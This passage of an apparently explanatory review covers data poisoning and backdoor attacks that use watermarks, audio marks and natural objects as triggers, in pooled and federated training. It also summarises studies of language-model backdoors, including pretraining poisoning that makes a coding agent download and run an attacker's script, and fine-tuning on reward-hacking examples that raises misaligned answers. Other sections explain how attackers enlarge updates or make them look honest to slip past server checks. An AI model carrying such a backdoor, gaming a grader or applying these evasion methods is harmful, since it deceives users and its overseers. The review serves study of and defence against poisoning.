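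Their own method, MetaPoison, works without an overlay. It simulates two training steps on each of 24 partly trained networks, measures how the chosen image's classification changes, and adjusts the poisons accordingly. When networks were trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 with 1% of the data poisoned, it succeeded in 40% to 90% of cases, depending on the network and the classes. So the overlay solves a problem specific to feature collision, and clean-label attacks in general do not need it. Feature collision is still used as a test case, and is one of the three clean-label attacks considered in *SAGE* (2026), a method for cleaning poisoned training data.

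### Marks that make a whole dataset hard to learn from

A watermark on correctly labelled images can also ruin a model for everybody. Evtimov, Covert and colleagues (2021), in *Disrupting Model Training with Adversarial Shortcuts*, proposed this to protect people who publish photos but don't want anyone to train on them. They gave each class a visible handwritten number. In CIFAR-10, "airplane" is class 0, so every airplane photo carries a zero. The much larger ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so its numbers have up to three digits, and every corgi photo carries 263. The handwriting varies from image to image, which makes the marks harder to remove.

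The blending rule is

$$x' = \alpha M + (1-\alpha)\,M x + (1-M)\,x$$

where $x$ is the original image with pixel values from 0 to 1, $M$ is 1 inside the strokes of the number and 0 elsewhere, and $\alpha$ is the opacity. Outside the strokes the image stays as it was. Inside them, each pixel moves towards white. At an opacity of 0.5, a pixel with the value 0.4 becomes 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7.

The number predicts the label perfectly and is easier to learn than the features that distinguish a corgi from other dogs. A model that relies on the number does poorly on ordinary photos without one. At an opacity of 0.5, the best accuracy on unmarked images fell from above 70% to below 40% on CIFAR-10 and from above 50% to below 30% on ImageNet. Evtimov and colleagues trained for a short time and acknowledge that their unprotected models were not the best possible, so the drop in accuracy might differ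 for a well-tuned model.

NIST would class this as availability poisoning, and a routine accuracy test would detect it. It also relies on marking the entire training set. A hospital that supplies a fifth of the scans can mark only its own, and the model would still learn what a tumour looks like from the other four fifths. Evtimov and colleagues measured only the loss of accuracy on unmarked images. They did not test whether adding a zero to a picture of a dog would make the model classify it as "airplane", though it probably would if the model relies on the numbers.

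### Audio marks as triggers

Developers of provenance marks and attackers designing triggers both want a signal that people can't notice and that survives compression, noise and filtering. In *Bloodroot*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) used AudioSeal, a neural network that adds provenance marks to recordings, to generate a trigger for speech classifiers.

Bloodroot tests the attack on two tasks. In the first, a classifier recognises single spoken words from a set of 10 or 30, and the attacker wants it to answer "left". In the second, a classifier identifies the speaker, either among 125 people or in the full VoxCeleb collection, and the attacker wants it to answer with one particular person's identity. The researchers marked 1% of the training clips and changed their labels to the target class, so the results are evidence about marks that are hard to hear, not about correctly labelled data.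 The paper describes a clean-label variant but gives no separate results for it.

The researchers used two versions of AudioSeal. One was the original with its mark amplified five times, and the other had additional training meant to make the mark less audible and more effective. They compared these with older triggers, the best of which was an ultrasonic pulse. The table shows results for the ResNet-18 network. In each of the last three columns, the first number is the attack success rate and the second is PESQ, a computed score for speech quality that reaches about 4.5 for an undamaged recording.

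| Task | Clean accuracy (retrained mark) | AudioSeal as it came | Retrained AudioSeal | Ultrasonic pulse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 words | 94.82% | 95.09% / 3.00 | 93.85% / 3.32 | 97.26% / 2.50 |
| 30 words | 95.86% | 96.88% / 3.03 | 95.12% / 3.38 | 96.44% / 2.89 |
| 125 speakers | 92.00% | 97.60% / 3.04 | 96.00% / 3.33 | 92.80% / 2.81 |
| Full VoxCeleb | 91.77% | 99.04% / 3.08 | 99.36% / 3.32 | 97.92% / 2.87 |

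The audio marks work about as well as the ultrasonic pulse and damage the recording less. The paper presents the retrained version as having a higher success rate, which is not what its table shows. Across the eight combinations of two networks and four datasets, at the settings in the table, retraining lowered the success rate in six, raised it in one and left it unchanged in one. Retraining does improve the sound, and at equal sound quality the retrained version had the higher success rate.

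The researchers judged audibility with PESQ and a similar score for intelligibility, not by asking listeners. They also compared clean accuracy only between attacks, not with a model trained on clean data, so the figures don't show how much the poisoning reduced it. The similar values for five quite different triggers suggest that the reduction was small.

The retrained mark still worked as a trigger on 53.49% of clips after the researchers removed all frequencies above about 3,800 hertz from the test recordings. The same filtering reduced the ultrasonic pulse's success rate on the ten-word task from 97.26% to 1.28%. *Bloodroot* also reports that halving the poison to 0.5% of the clips reduced the success rate to about 50%.

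### A mark that declares the poison

Some people poison data for a purpose they consider legitimate, as Evtimov and colleagues did. Zhu and colleagues start from the problem this creates for honest users. In their example, a company publishes video frames from cars and poisons them so that nobody can train a useful model without permission. A research lab that has permission needs to know that the files are poisoned, so the company adds a second, faint pattern and gives the lab a secret key that detects it. This pattern marks the data as poisoned and does not act as a trigger or identify the owner.

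The key is a list of numbers, one for each value in the image. The detector multiplies each image value by the matching number, adds up the products and compares the total with a threshold. The mark shifts some of the image values slightly up or down, in the direction that raises the total. Someone with the wrong key can do no better than guess whether an image is marked.

In the first of two schemes, post-poisoning watermarking, a third party adds the mark to data that is already poisoned. In the second, poisoning-concurrent watermarking, the poisoner adds the mark and the poison at the same time, reserving some positions in the image for the mark and using the others for the poison. The mark's length, $q$, is the number of marked positions.

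A longer mark is easier to detect because each marked position adds to the total. The mark's contribution has to stand out from the noise contributed by the image itself. The positive and negative terms in that noise largely cancel, so it grows only with the square root of the number of positions the key covers. A third party's key covers all $d$ values in the image, so the mark's length must be proportional to $\sqrt{d}/\epsilon_w$, where $\epsilon_w$ is the largest change the mark makes to any value. The poisoner's key picks up less noise because it covers only the reserved positions, so a length proportional to $1/\epsilon_w^2$ is enough.

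In the poisoner's scheme, the mark also has a maximum length, because the poison can't use the positions reserved for the mark. The proof guarantees that the poison still works for marks up to a length proportional to $\sqrt{d}/\epsilon_p$, where $\epsilon_p$ is the largest change the poison makes. The third party's scheme has no such limit, since its mark doesn't displace the poison. But the mark's changes are added to the poison's, which makes the image look less natural.

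A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. With changes of up to 16/255, and ignoring constant factors, the third party needs a watermark length of about 880, and the poisoner can use about 250 to 880. These are only order-of-magnitude estimates, but the experiments roughly match them. The table shows the results for the *Narcissus* trigger. Detection is the chance that a marked image has a higher total than an unmarked one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

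| Mark length | Third party: detection | Third party: attack success | Poisoner: detection | Poisoner: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 95.04% | – | 95.04% |
| 100 | 0.552 | 93.01% | 0.929 | 91.30% |
| 500 | 0.951 | 93.11% | 0.997 | 95.03% |
| 1,000 | 0.997 | 92.43% | 0.999 | 92.03% |
| 1,500 | 1.000 | 91.05% | 1.000 | 80.60% |
| 2,000 | 1.000 | 90.37% | 1.000 | 22.46% |
| 3,000 | 1.000 | 90.02% | 1.000 | 9.75% |

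The poisoner's own mark is easier to detect at short lengths, but at long ones it stops the backdoor from working. At a length of 3,000, it leaves only 72 values for the poison, and the attack's success rate drops to about the target class's share of the test set. A length of 500 to 1,000 gives almost perfect detection and weakens the attack only slightly. A text backdoor in a classifier for film-review sentences behaved similarly. As the poisoner's mark grew from 100 to 600 positions, detection rose from 0.969 to 0.999 and attack success fell from 97.2% to 72.3%.

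The third party's mark has no maximum length in theory, but it can weaken the poison. With another backdoor, AdvSc, attack success fell from 95.53% without a mark to 74.82% with a mark of length 3,000. Zhu and colleagues think this is because AdvSc depends on the top left quarter of the image.

The watermark can also reduce accuracy by itself. Zhu and colleagues added it to unpoisoned CIFAR-10 images and trained a model on them. With changes of up to 16/255 and a watermark length of 1,000, accuracy fell from 95.25% to 92.87%. With changes twice as large and a length of 2,500, it fell to 83.20%. That 12-point loss is substantial for a mark that serves as a label, though the researchers call the loss minimal even for large changes.

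They also tried to remove the mark by blanking out the marked positions. This reduced detection to guessing and weakened the poison, but did not eliminate it. In one of these tests, with a dataset poisoned to be unlearnable, blanking raised the model's accuracy from 9% to only 61%, against 95% for unpoisoned data. They conclude that removal is no concern because a mark has no purpose once the poison is gone, but anyone who received that blanked dataset would have harmful data without a detectable mark to warn them.

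## How one participant's poisoned data reaches the shared model

When the five hospitals pool their scans, the employee's poisoned files go straight into the training set and count as much as any others. In federated learning, the poison first has to change one hospital's update, and the server then averages that update with the others.

### Pooled data and a check on accuracy

A consortium that pools its data can reject a joint model that performs worse than the models its members could train alone. Hayes and Ohrimenko (2019), in *Contamination Attacks and Mitigation in Multi-Party Machine Learning*, tested whether this check stops poisoning. In their set-up, ten parties send their data to a trusted server, which trains one joint model on all the data and one local model for each party. A party receives the joint model only if that model makes fewer errors than the party's local model on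 validation data that the server keeps out of training.

The attacker sends mostly useful data but edits some records to create a false link between an attribute and a label. In the paper's example, several banks train a model to decide on mortgage applications. One bank sets an attribute such as gender or race to a chosen value in some of its records and changes the outcome to "rejected". The other banks then turn down more applicants from that group, and those applicants may become customers of the dishonest bank.

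The table shows how often the joint model gave the attacker's label to held-out records with the chosen attribute, averaged over 50 runs. The edited records made up 5% of all training data, or half of one party's contribution.

| Data | False link | No edited records | 5% edited records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census records | Race "Black" → low education | 0% | 22% |
| Credit card customers | Single men → will default | 11% | 23% |
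| Newsgroup posts | The word "computer" → baseball | 0% | 37% |
| Newsgroup posts | The word "BMW" → baseball | 0% | 38% |

In every test, the joint model was still more accurate on the validation data than a local model, so the server would have released it. The benefit of ten times as much data outweighed the harm from the edits. Hayes and Ohrimenko also tried checking accuracy label by label, comparing the parties' attributes statistically, and retraining without each party in turn. They judged these checks insufficient as a general defence because they depended on the type of data, gave unreliable results or took too much computation.

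Unlike watermarks, these attributes occur naturally, so the attacker doesn't have to add anything to an input at test time. This probably also explains why the success rates are so much lower than those for blended marks. The honest parties also have records of single men, with true labels, and these weaken the false link.

The members of a consortium know one another, but developers of language models train on web text that anyone can write. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained models from scratch on text of which 0.1% was poisoned, then used clean data to turn them into agents that type commands on a computer. The trigger was a file path containing the word "anthropic", and it made the agent download and run an attacker's script. The largest model, with 4 billion parameters, did this for 92.7% of the test prompts, but a prompt counted as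 a success if any of 32 samples contained the malicious command. If all prompts were equally vulnerable, a rate of 8% per sample would produce that figure. A trigger made of a rare string of characters, which is closer to a watermark because the attacker has to insert it, worked on 10.5% of prompts by the same measure. Models trained without the poison never produced the command.

### A worked example of dilution

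When participants pool their data, it doesn't matter whether the poisoned examples come from one of them or several, but it does matter in federated learning, because the server averages the participants' updates and training continues for many rounds.

Suppose a single number measures how strongly the shared model links the logo with "clear". Ten participants with equal weights take part in each round. The attacker's local training raises the number by 1, and each honest participant's training lowers it by 0.05. Honest scans don't contain the logo, but training on them changes some of the parameters that the backdoor uses. A round with the attacker changes the link by

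$$\frac{1 + 9 \times (-0.05)}{10} = 0.055$$

and a round without the attacker changes it by −0.05. If the attacker joins every round, the link reaches 1.1 after 20 rounds. If it joins one round in ten, two honest rounds are enough to erase what it gained, and the link fades. With these numbers, the attacker has to join about 48% of the rounds to break even.

For $m$ attackers among $K$ participants, the change in one round is

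$$\Delta = \frac{m\,a - (K-m)\,h}{K}$$

where $a$ is the attacker's push and $h$ is the honest participant's push in the other direction. Two attackers among ten give +0.16. One attacker among five also gives +0.16, and hospitals in a small consortium would probably all join every round. The hospital employee is therefore much better placed than the owner of one phone among millions, whom the server may select only once.

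The example is too simple in one respect, because honest training can only weaken a link that exists. If each honest participant's push is instead 5% of the link's current strength, an attacker who joins every round brings the link to a stable level of about 2.2. One who joins every tenth round keeps it between about 0.16 and 0.25. This weaker link might still be enough to change the model's prediction when the watermark is very opaque or the scan is hard to classify.

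Adding clean data doesn't always weaken a backdoor. In *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on examples of cheating in programming tasks, all with a prompt stating that the only goal was to pass the grading script. Afterward, the model gave misaligned answers 7% of the time, about as often as before training. When the researchers added clean examples with an ordinary prompt, so that only 20% of the data was poisoned, the rate under the grading-script prompt rose to 16%.

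They suggest that a model trained only on poisoned examples can learn to link the behaviour to the task, because the task and the trigger always occur together. Clean examples contain the task without the trigger, so the model learns to link the behaviour to the trigger instead. They found the same effect in a digit classifier with mislabelled images. They trained each model on one combined dataset and did not average updates. In federated learning, an attacker who keeps some ordinary scans alongside the marked ones already provides the contrast between clean and poisoned examples.

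### How many attackers take part, and how often

Success rates from different federated experiments are hard to compare. In some studies the attacker joins a single round, in others it joins at fixed intervals, and in others all attackers join every round for a while. *BackFed*, a benchmark, also reports mistakes in published code. Most attacks added the trigger after rescaling the image's pixel values, although a real attacker can only change the original image. One attack, A3FL, also used pixel values outside the possible range, and it became much weaker once *BackFed* corrected this.

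The benchmark runs all attacks under the same conditions. In its CIFAR-10 test, 100 participants first train a model honestly for 2,000 rounds, until its clean accuracy is about 74%. Ten of them then start poisoning. The server picks ten participants at random for each round. On average, one is an attacker, but about a third of the rounds have none. The attack lasts 300 rounds, and 300 honest rounds follow. A second test uses FEMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters divided by writer among 3,550 participants, 30 of whom take part in each round.

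In the table, success is the average attack success rate over the last 30 rounds of the attack. Lifespan is the number of honest rounds for which the rate stayed above 50%.

| Trigger | CIFAR-10: success | CIFAR-10: lifespan | FEMNIST: success | FEMNIST: lifespan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed patch | 58.2% | 263 | 65.2% | 48 |
| Patch split among the attackers | 37.8% | 0 | 0.2% | 0 |
| Unusual images | 46.6% | 0 | 91.6% | 198 |
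| Patch optimised against the model (A3FL) | 96.9% | 299 | 60.1% | 40 |
| Pattern from a trained generator (IBA) | 100.0% | 299 | 97.6% | 299 |

The fixed patch most resembles the hospital employee's logo, but it is a small opaque square rather than a faint overlay. The unusual images have no added mark. A blended watermark might work better or worse than any of these.

Testing the trigger on a control model trained on clean data matters more for the optimised triggers than for the other triggers. On CIFAR-10, the IBA pattern had a success rate of up to 60% before the attackers had poisoned anything. It already worked as a universal perturbation, so the final success rate of 100% overstates the effect of the poisoning.

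Attackers who also tamper with their updates can succeed in a single round. In another test, all the attackers joined the same round and enlarged their updates to offset the averaging. The fixed patch then had a success rate of 99.4% on CIFAR-10 and 87.6% on the handwritten characters. In the worked example, multiplying the attacker's push by ten raises the change in one round from 0.055 to 0.955. Someone who only poisons data can't enlarge their update directly, but if the server weights updates by dataset size, they can gain influence by overstating how many examples they have. *BackFed* gives all participants equal weight for this reason. Attackers who control their updates can also make them resemble honest ones so that the server's checks are less likely to reject them.

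### Unequal data between participants

One hospital may see mostly lung cancer patients and another mostly healthy people being screened. Their updates then change the shared model in different directions and partly cancel out. But attackers who all want the same backdoor can send updates that change the model in the same direction.

Suppose 90 honest participants send updates of equal length, each at right angles to the others. Their sum is only about 9.5 (the square root of 90) times as long as one update. Ten attackers who send identical updates of the same length produce a sum 10 times as long as one update, so they match the combined effect of the 90 honest participants. If the honest updates all pointed the same way, their sum would be 90 times as long as one update.

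*A Client-level Assessment of Collaborative Backdoor Poisoning in Non-IID Federated Learning* (Lai, Khalil and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack built on this principle. The attacker first trains a backdoored model on the data of the participants it controls. In every round they join, these participants send an update that points from the current shared model towards the backdoored one. According to the paper's analysis, the more the honest participants' data differ, the fewer participants the attacker needs to control. When the attacker controlled 0.5% of participants, the backdoor worked more than 70% of the time for 15% of the honest participants.

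An average over all participants could hide such a result. If the success rate were 70% for 15% of the participants and 10% for the rest, the average would be only 19%. Lai and colleagues found that the risk was highest for participants whose data resembled the attackers'. In the hospital case, the risk would be highest for hospitals whose patients were most like the patients at the employee's hospital.

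This attack is model poisoning. When Lai and colleagues tried ordinary data poisoning on a text dataset with 5,600 participants, varying how unequal the data were changed the result only modestly, as did raising the share of attackers from 0.1% to 1%. So unequal data clearly help attackers who coordinate their updates, but there is less evidence that they help someone who only adds logos to scans. The main attack used a slight warping of the image as its trigger and, for text, a fixed term. Warping moves pixels without adding a pattern, so it isn't a watermark.

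### Splitting one mark among several participants

Attackers at several hospitals can divide the logo among themselves. One marks scans with the logo's top left quarter, another with the top right, and so on. At test time, they put the whole logo on a scan. Xie and colleagues introduced this design in 2020 as the distributed backdoor attack, or DBA. They reported that four attackers with one piece each achieved a stronger, longer-lasting and harder-to-detect backdoor than one attacker with the whole pattern.

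In *BackFed*, however, the split patch did worse than the whole one, although both used the same number of attackers and trigger pixels. *BackFed* attributes this to random selection, which rarely puts all four attackers in the same round. In the original experiments, they all joined the same rounds.

In *SoK*, a review with new experiments, Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026) point out a flaw in the original comparison. Four attackers send more poisoned updates than one, so their advantage may not come from splitting the mark. None of the 19 studies they reviewed had compared a split mark with a whole mark used by the same attackers. They made this comparison in 875 training runs, most with 100 participants, ten of whom joined each round. The runs had one attacker using the whole mark, four attackers using the whole mark, or four attackers using one piece each.

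Adding attackers raised the success rate in every case, by an average of 7.5 to 83.4 percentage points depending on the dataset, the network and the number of attackers. Splitting the mark among the same attackers changed the success rate by between −16.5 and +18.5 points when both versions had the same amount of tuning. The number of attackers matters so much because a larger group takes part in training more often. In the worked example, a single attacker among 100 participants joins only one round in ten, while four attackers together fill an average of four places every ten rounds.

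Lian and colleagues also repeated the original experiment, in which the attackers send enlarged updates in rounds 1, 3, 5 and 7. After 100 further honest rounds, the split mark's success rate was 8.5 points higher than that of one attacker who had sent a single update, which agrees with the original claim. But when four attackers each used the whole mark, their success rate was 22.8 points higher than the single-update attacker's, and one attacker who sent four updates came within 6.1 points of those four. The split mark's advantage therefore came from sending four poisoned updates, not from dividing the mark into four pieces.

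The effect of splitting the mark also depends on where the pieces are placed. The original mark is four thin bars close together in one corner of the image. With this layout on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-18 network, splitting lowered the success rate after 100 honest rounds by 9.6 points. Splitting raised the rate by 3.8 points when the bars were eight pixels apart, and by 16.6 points when there was one bar in each corner of the image. Moving the bars from the original layout to the corners raised the rate by 28.5 points for attackers who used pieces, but by only 2.3 points for those who used the whole mark. With the corner layout, splitting also raised the rate with a second network, on greyscale images and, slightly, on traffic signs.

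A single piece of the mark can trigger the attack in a model trained on the pieces. The best single piece was typically 86% as successful as the full mark in these models, compared with 19% in models trained on the full mark. The toy model from the face-recognition example suggests a reason. If a poisoned scan contains only one quarter of the logo, training has to make that quarter strong enough to change the answer by itself, whereas each quarter needs to contribute only part of the effect if every poisoned scan contains the whole logo. An attacker who has split the logo could therefore use a smaller, less noticeable mark at test time.

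The comparison between one and four attackers is solid because all the runs agree. The layout results are more tentative because Lian and colleagues added those experiments after they knew the main results, and each set-up had only five pairs of runs. They used only opaque bars as marks, so the effect of splitting a faint overlay is unknown. Its pieces would be far apart because an overlay covers the whole image.

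### What happens after the attacker leaves

In the worked example, a link of 1.1 disappears after 22 honest rounds. The fixed patch in *BackFed* lasted longer, with a success rate above 50% for 263 rounds on CIFAR-10 and 48 on handwritten characters. *BackFed* argues that a fixed patch should fade relatively fast, because the model has memorised one specific pattern and honest training keeps strengthening the natural features. It expects backdoors based on unusual images to last longer, since they rely on more general features. The lifespans on handwritten characters fit this, but those on CIFAR-10 do not. The unusual images never had a success rate above 50.5% on CIFAR-10, so they had almost no chance of staying above 50% for long.

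The server's step size also affects how long a backdoor lasts. In the worked example, a larger step multiplies both the +0.055 and the −0.05, so the backdoor forms faster during the attack and fades faster afterwards. *BackFed* found this pattern with the fixed patch, where a step size of 0.1 slowed the attack but made the backdoor last longer. It suggests 0.4 to 0.6 as a compromise.

Backdoors in text models faded much less. Attackers made up 10% of the participants in two tests, where one model predicted the next word of a Reddit comment and the other classified the sentiment of tweets. The trigger was a fixed sentence, which is a text watermark in the broad sense. In the Reddit test, for example, the words "pasta from Astoria tastes" made the model predict "delicious". The backdoors' success rate stayed above 95% for 200 honest rounds after the attack. However, these attackers poisoned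 all their examples and enlarged their updates, so the results don't show how long a backdoor from data poisoning alone would last.

Some of the best-known figures on persistence come from the full combination backdoor attack (FCBA), published in 2024. It divides the trigger into four parts and gives each of 14 attackers a different combination of one, two or three parts. Lian and colleagues report its success rates after 120 rounds with only honest participants as 99.5% on handwritten digits, 79.5% on CIFAR-10 and 57.8% on German traffic signs. The original study doesn't state how many of the 14 attackers joined each round, which affects how strong the backdoor is when they leave.

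Lian and colleagues tested how much of this persistence is due to the combinations. In their CIFAR-10 test, most of it came from having more attackers. After 100 honest rounds, 14 attackers with the whole mark were 58.2 points more successful than one attacker with the whole mark, and giving the 14 attackers different combinations instead added another 9.1 points. Overlap also helps to some extent, since the backdoor kept 10 to 14 points more of its success on CIFAR-10 when each of four attackers used two neighbouring pieces instead of one.

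Twelve of the 19 studies in the review did not test the backdoor after a period of honest training, so their success rates apply to a model that is still under attack. That may be the relevant case for the five hospitals, since the employee can keep poisoning until the last round and the consortium then adopts the model as it stands. In both the benchmark and the review, the attacks started on models that had already learned the task. An attacker who poisons only the early rounds would probably do worse, because the honest updates are still large at that stage and many more follow.

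### Natural objects as triggers

SABLE, the federated learning attack in *Beyond Corner Patches*, uses triggers that could plausibly belong in the scene, such as sunglasses on a person, unlike a logo on a scan. In one task, a model sorts photos of celebrities by hair colour, and the attack is meant to make it answer "black" when the person wears sunglasses. In the other, a model recognises German traffic signs, and the attack is meant to make it classify a stop sign as a priority sign when a small blue hat appears above it.

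Each of the eight participants holds 1,000 portraits in the first task and 500 traffic signs in the second. Two participants are attackers. All eight join every round, which makes this set-up closer to a hospital consortium than *BackFed*'s is. The attackers use an image-editing model that follows written instructions, for example to add black sunglasses to a person. Each attacker has 300 edited portraits or 100 edited stop signs. The researchers discarded edits with obvious flaws.

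They compared two ways of using these images. Plain poisoning trains on clean and edited images together. SABLE also trains the model to give an edited image different internal features from the original, and it keeps the attacker's parameters close to those of the shared model. These are the results when the server simply averages the updates:

| Task and network | Clean accuracy, six honest participants only | Plain poisoning: clean accuracy / attack success | SABLE: clean accuracy / attack success |
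|---|---|---|---|
| Hair colour, ResNet-18 | 86.0% | 85.2% / 77.2% | 84.5% / 81.3% |
| Hair colour, VGG-16 | 84.3% | 87.0% / 91.6% | 87.0% / 91.7% |
| Traffic signs, VGG-16 | 96.8% | 94.5% / 96.6% | 97.4% / 100.0% |

When the server uses ordinary averaging, plain poisoning works almost as well as SABLE, the more elaborate method, and the differences between them are within the variation from run to run. An attacker in this setting therefore needs little more than an image editor and control of a quarter of the participants. SABLE has a clearer advantage when the server uses certain rules designed to resist poisoning. Attack success rose steadily as the researchers increased the share of attackers from 10% to 40%.

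The comparison model is an imperfect control because it learned from six participants instead of eight, so it lacked some of the clean data as well as the poison. This may be why it was less accurate than the poisoned model in the second row. The tables also omit the accidental trigger rate. Sunglasses add a dark area close to the hair, which might make even an unpoisoned model answer "black" more often. Without that rate, it is unclear how much of the 77% to 92% success on hair colour comes from the backdoor.

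The researchers made the test images with the same editing program, so these rates don't show how well real sunglasses would work. In the face-recognition experiment, real glasses gave less consistent results than digital ones. Sunglasses and hats are not watermarks, because they are part of the scene in the edited picture rather than a pattern blended over it. The results are still relevant to watermarks because they show that averaging with six honest participants did not remove a backdoor that two participants kept reinforcing.

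### Training without a server

When participants exchange models directly, without a server, a poisoned update first affects the attacker's neighbours and then spreads from them to others. Suppose ten hospitals form a ring and each replaces its model with the average of its own and its two neighbours' models. If one hospital has raised its link between the logo and "clear" by 1, the first exchange leaves an increase of one third at that hospital and both neighbours, and none at the other seven. If the exchanges continue without further training, the increase approaches 0.1 everywhere, as it would with a server.

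The attacker's position also changes the final result when some hospitals have more connections than others. Suppose one hospital exchanges models with all nine others, which exchange models only with it, and every hospital again averages its own model with those of its neighbours. A hospital's influence on the final model is then proportional to its number of connections plus one. The central hospital has a weight of 10/28, or about 36%, and each of the others has 2/28, or about 7%. With the same number of poisoned scans, an employee at the central hospital would have five times as much influence as one elsewhere.

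There is much less experimental evidence on this form of training. Only one of the 19 studies that Lian and colleagues reviewed used it. They cite that study and one other as evidence that the attackers' position in the network affects how often the backdoor works.

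## How a model trained without the attack responds to watermarked inputs

Suppose a tester lays a logo over 1,000 tumour scans, and the five hospitals' joint model classifies 300 of them as "clear". A backdoor could cause these errors, but so could ordinary weaknesses of image classifiers. Models trained without the attack also misclassify watermarked images, sometimes many of them. To interpret the 300 errors, the tester needs to know how many errors a control model trained without the attack makes, and what causes them.

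### Three causes of error without an attack

A watermark can hide part of the object, as when a logo covers a tumour, and a larger or more opaque mark hides more. The errors then depend on where the mark is, and the model tends to mistake the object for something similar, such as one dog breed for another. A plain rectangle of the same size and opacity in the same place should reduce accuracy about as much.

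A marked image can also differ from the training data even when the whole object remains visible, because strokes across a photo add edges and textures that the model was not trained to ignore. The resulting errors may be spread over many classes or concentrated in a few, but they are unrelated to marks in the training data. Two networks trained on the same photos may respond quite differently. Training on randomly marked images should prevent most of these errors.

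Finally, the ordinary training data may contain marks similar to the watermark, mostly in one class. The model then learns the mark as a shortcut for that class, as in the toy model of poisoning, and assigns the watermarked images it misclassifies to that class. The watermark also raises accuracy on images that belong to the class, which the other two causes would not normally do.

The causes are harder to separate when a model has only two possible answers. For example, a model might correctly classify 900 of 1,000 tumour scans and 900 of 1,000 clear scans without the mark. If the mark is just unfamiliar, the model might get 790 of each right with the mark. If the model links the mark with "clear", it might get 600 tumour scans and 980 clear scans right. Accuracy falls from 90% to 79% in both cases, and only the results for each class show the difference.

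Even results from a model trained without the attack can mislead, because a scan with a logo over the tumour looks clear. To find out whether the model missed the tumour because the logo hid it, the tester could move the logo to an empty corner or replace it with a plain rectangle.

### ImageNet-W and the "carton" class

The ImageNet photo collection contains a natural shortcut of this kind. Many training photos of cartons have a line of Chinese characters across the middle, naming a carton factory or a contact person. Many also have a web address or a date in the bottom right corner. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) describes earlier work that found that the network VGG16 used the Chinese characters to recognise cartons.

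Li, Evtimov and colleagues, in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023), measured how much such marks affect other models. They built a test set, ImageNet-W, from ImageNet's validation photos, 50 for each class. They laid the same six transparent characters, which spell the Chinese word for "shortcut" three times, over the centre of every photo. They didn't need to copy a factory's name, because they had found that models react to the presence of such characters, not to what they spell. None of the original validation photos of cartons has a mark like this.

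The two main measures are the change in accuracy over all 1,000 classes and the Carton Gap, which is the rise in accuracy on carton photos alone, where the mark points to the right answer. A third measure is the average probability that a model gives to "carton" over all the photos. The table gives results for some of the models.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Watermarked accuracy | Rise in accuracy on cartons | Rise in average "carton" probability |
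|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 49.4% | 40 points | 7.56 points |
| ResNet-50, self-supervised (MoCo v3) | 74.6% | 53.9% | 44 points | 2.94 points |
| RegNet | 80.8% | 66.7% | 32 points | 3.74 points |
| ViT-B/32 | 75.9% | 67.2% | 34 points | 1.20 points |
| ViT-L/16 | 79.6% | 73.4% | 34 points | 0.82 points |
| CLIP, ViT-L/14 | 76.5% | 72.1% | 12 points | 0.01 points |
| MAE, ViT-H/14 | 86.9% | 83.4% | 30 points | 0.43 points |
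| SWAG, ViT-H/14 | 88.5% | 85.4% | 18 points | 0.35 points |

Adding the watermark to test images made ResNet-50, a widely used network, lose more than a third of its correct answers, even though it was trained without the attack. Its accuracy on cartons rose by 40 points, from 48% without the mark. Across all the models tested, accuracy fell by an average of about 11 points overall but rose by about 27 points on cartons. Every model lost some accuracy, including those trained on billions of images from outside ImageNet. Accuracy on cartons rose even for CLIP, which was not trained on ImageNet's labels. Li and colleagues found marked carton photos in LAION, a huge collection of web images used to train some versions of CLIP, which could explain the rise.

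The two measures can give different impressions of the same model. MAE lost only 3.5 points overall, which looks like strong resilience, but its accuracy on cartons rose by 30 points. It had clearly learned the shortcut, and on most other photos the object outweighed it. (The carton figures are rough, since one photo in 50 is worth two points.)

ViT-B/32 and ResNet-50 learned from the same photos and were about equally accurate on unmarked ones, but on watermarked photos ViT-B/32 lost 8.7 points of accuracy and ResNet-50 lost 26.7. A tester who used one as the control for the other would therefore misjudge the drop to expect without the attack by 18 points.

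The carton shortcut probably explains only part of ResNet-50's 26.7-point drop in accuracy. The model's average probability for "carton" rose by 7.56 points. Even if that whole rise came from the photos that the model newly got wrong, the probability of "carton" would have risen by an average of only about 28 points on those photos. That can be enough to make "carton" the top prediction among 1,000 classes, but the model probably assigned many of those photos to other classes.

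Hiding pixels explains only a small part of the drop. When Li and colleagues retrained just the last layer of a ResNet-50 on photos with randomly added watermarks, the drop shrank from 25.4 to 5.8 points. The watermark covers the same pixels before and after retraining, so hiding them can account for at most about 6 points. The rest must come from unfamiliarity or shortcuts, and this result can't separate the two because retraining counters both.

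### Many other classes react

Bykov, Müller and Höhne (2023), in *Mark My Words*, looked for effects beyond the carton class. They made four marked copies of each of 998 ImageNet photos, adding a random string of seven characters at a random position. The strings were in Chinese characters, Latin letters, Hindi characters or digits, with one copy for each type. They then ran 20 networks trained on ImageNet, from the early AlexNet to vision transformers, on the images.

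For each class, the researchers compared the network's scores for that class on marked and unmarked photos. They used the AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen marked photo scores higher than a randomly chosen unmarked one. An AUC of 0.5 means the mark doesn't consistently raise or lower the score, a value near 1 means it reliably raises the score, and a value near 0 means it reliably lowers it. They defined sensitivity as the larger of the AUC and one minus the AUC, so that reliable decreases would count as well as increases.

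Latin letters, Hindi characters and digits most raised the scores of classes that naturally involve text, such as "web site" and "book jacket", so the networks had learned a real association. Chinese characters had a much stronger effect, usually on classes unrelated to writing. Besides "carton", these included "monitor", "broom", "apron" and "safe". Almost all the networks had sensitive classes, and GoogLeNet had 285 out of 1,000. The scores of some classes fell when Chinese characters were present.

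ResNet-50 probably chose these other classes when the ImageNet-W watermark made it misclassify photos. But a class can be sensitive to a watermark without the network ever choosing it. If a watermark raised the probability of "broom" from 0.001% to 0.01% on every photo, the AUC would be close to 1, but the network would still never answer "broom". So 285 is the number of classes whose scores react to the watermark, and it doesn't measure lost accuracy.

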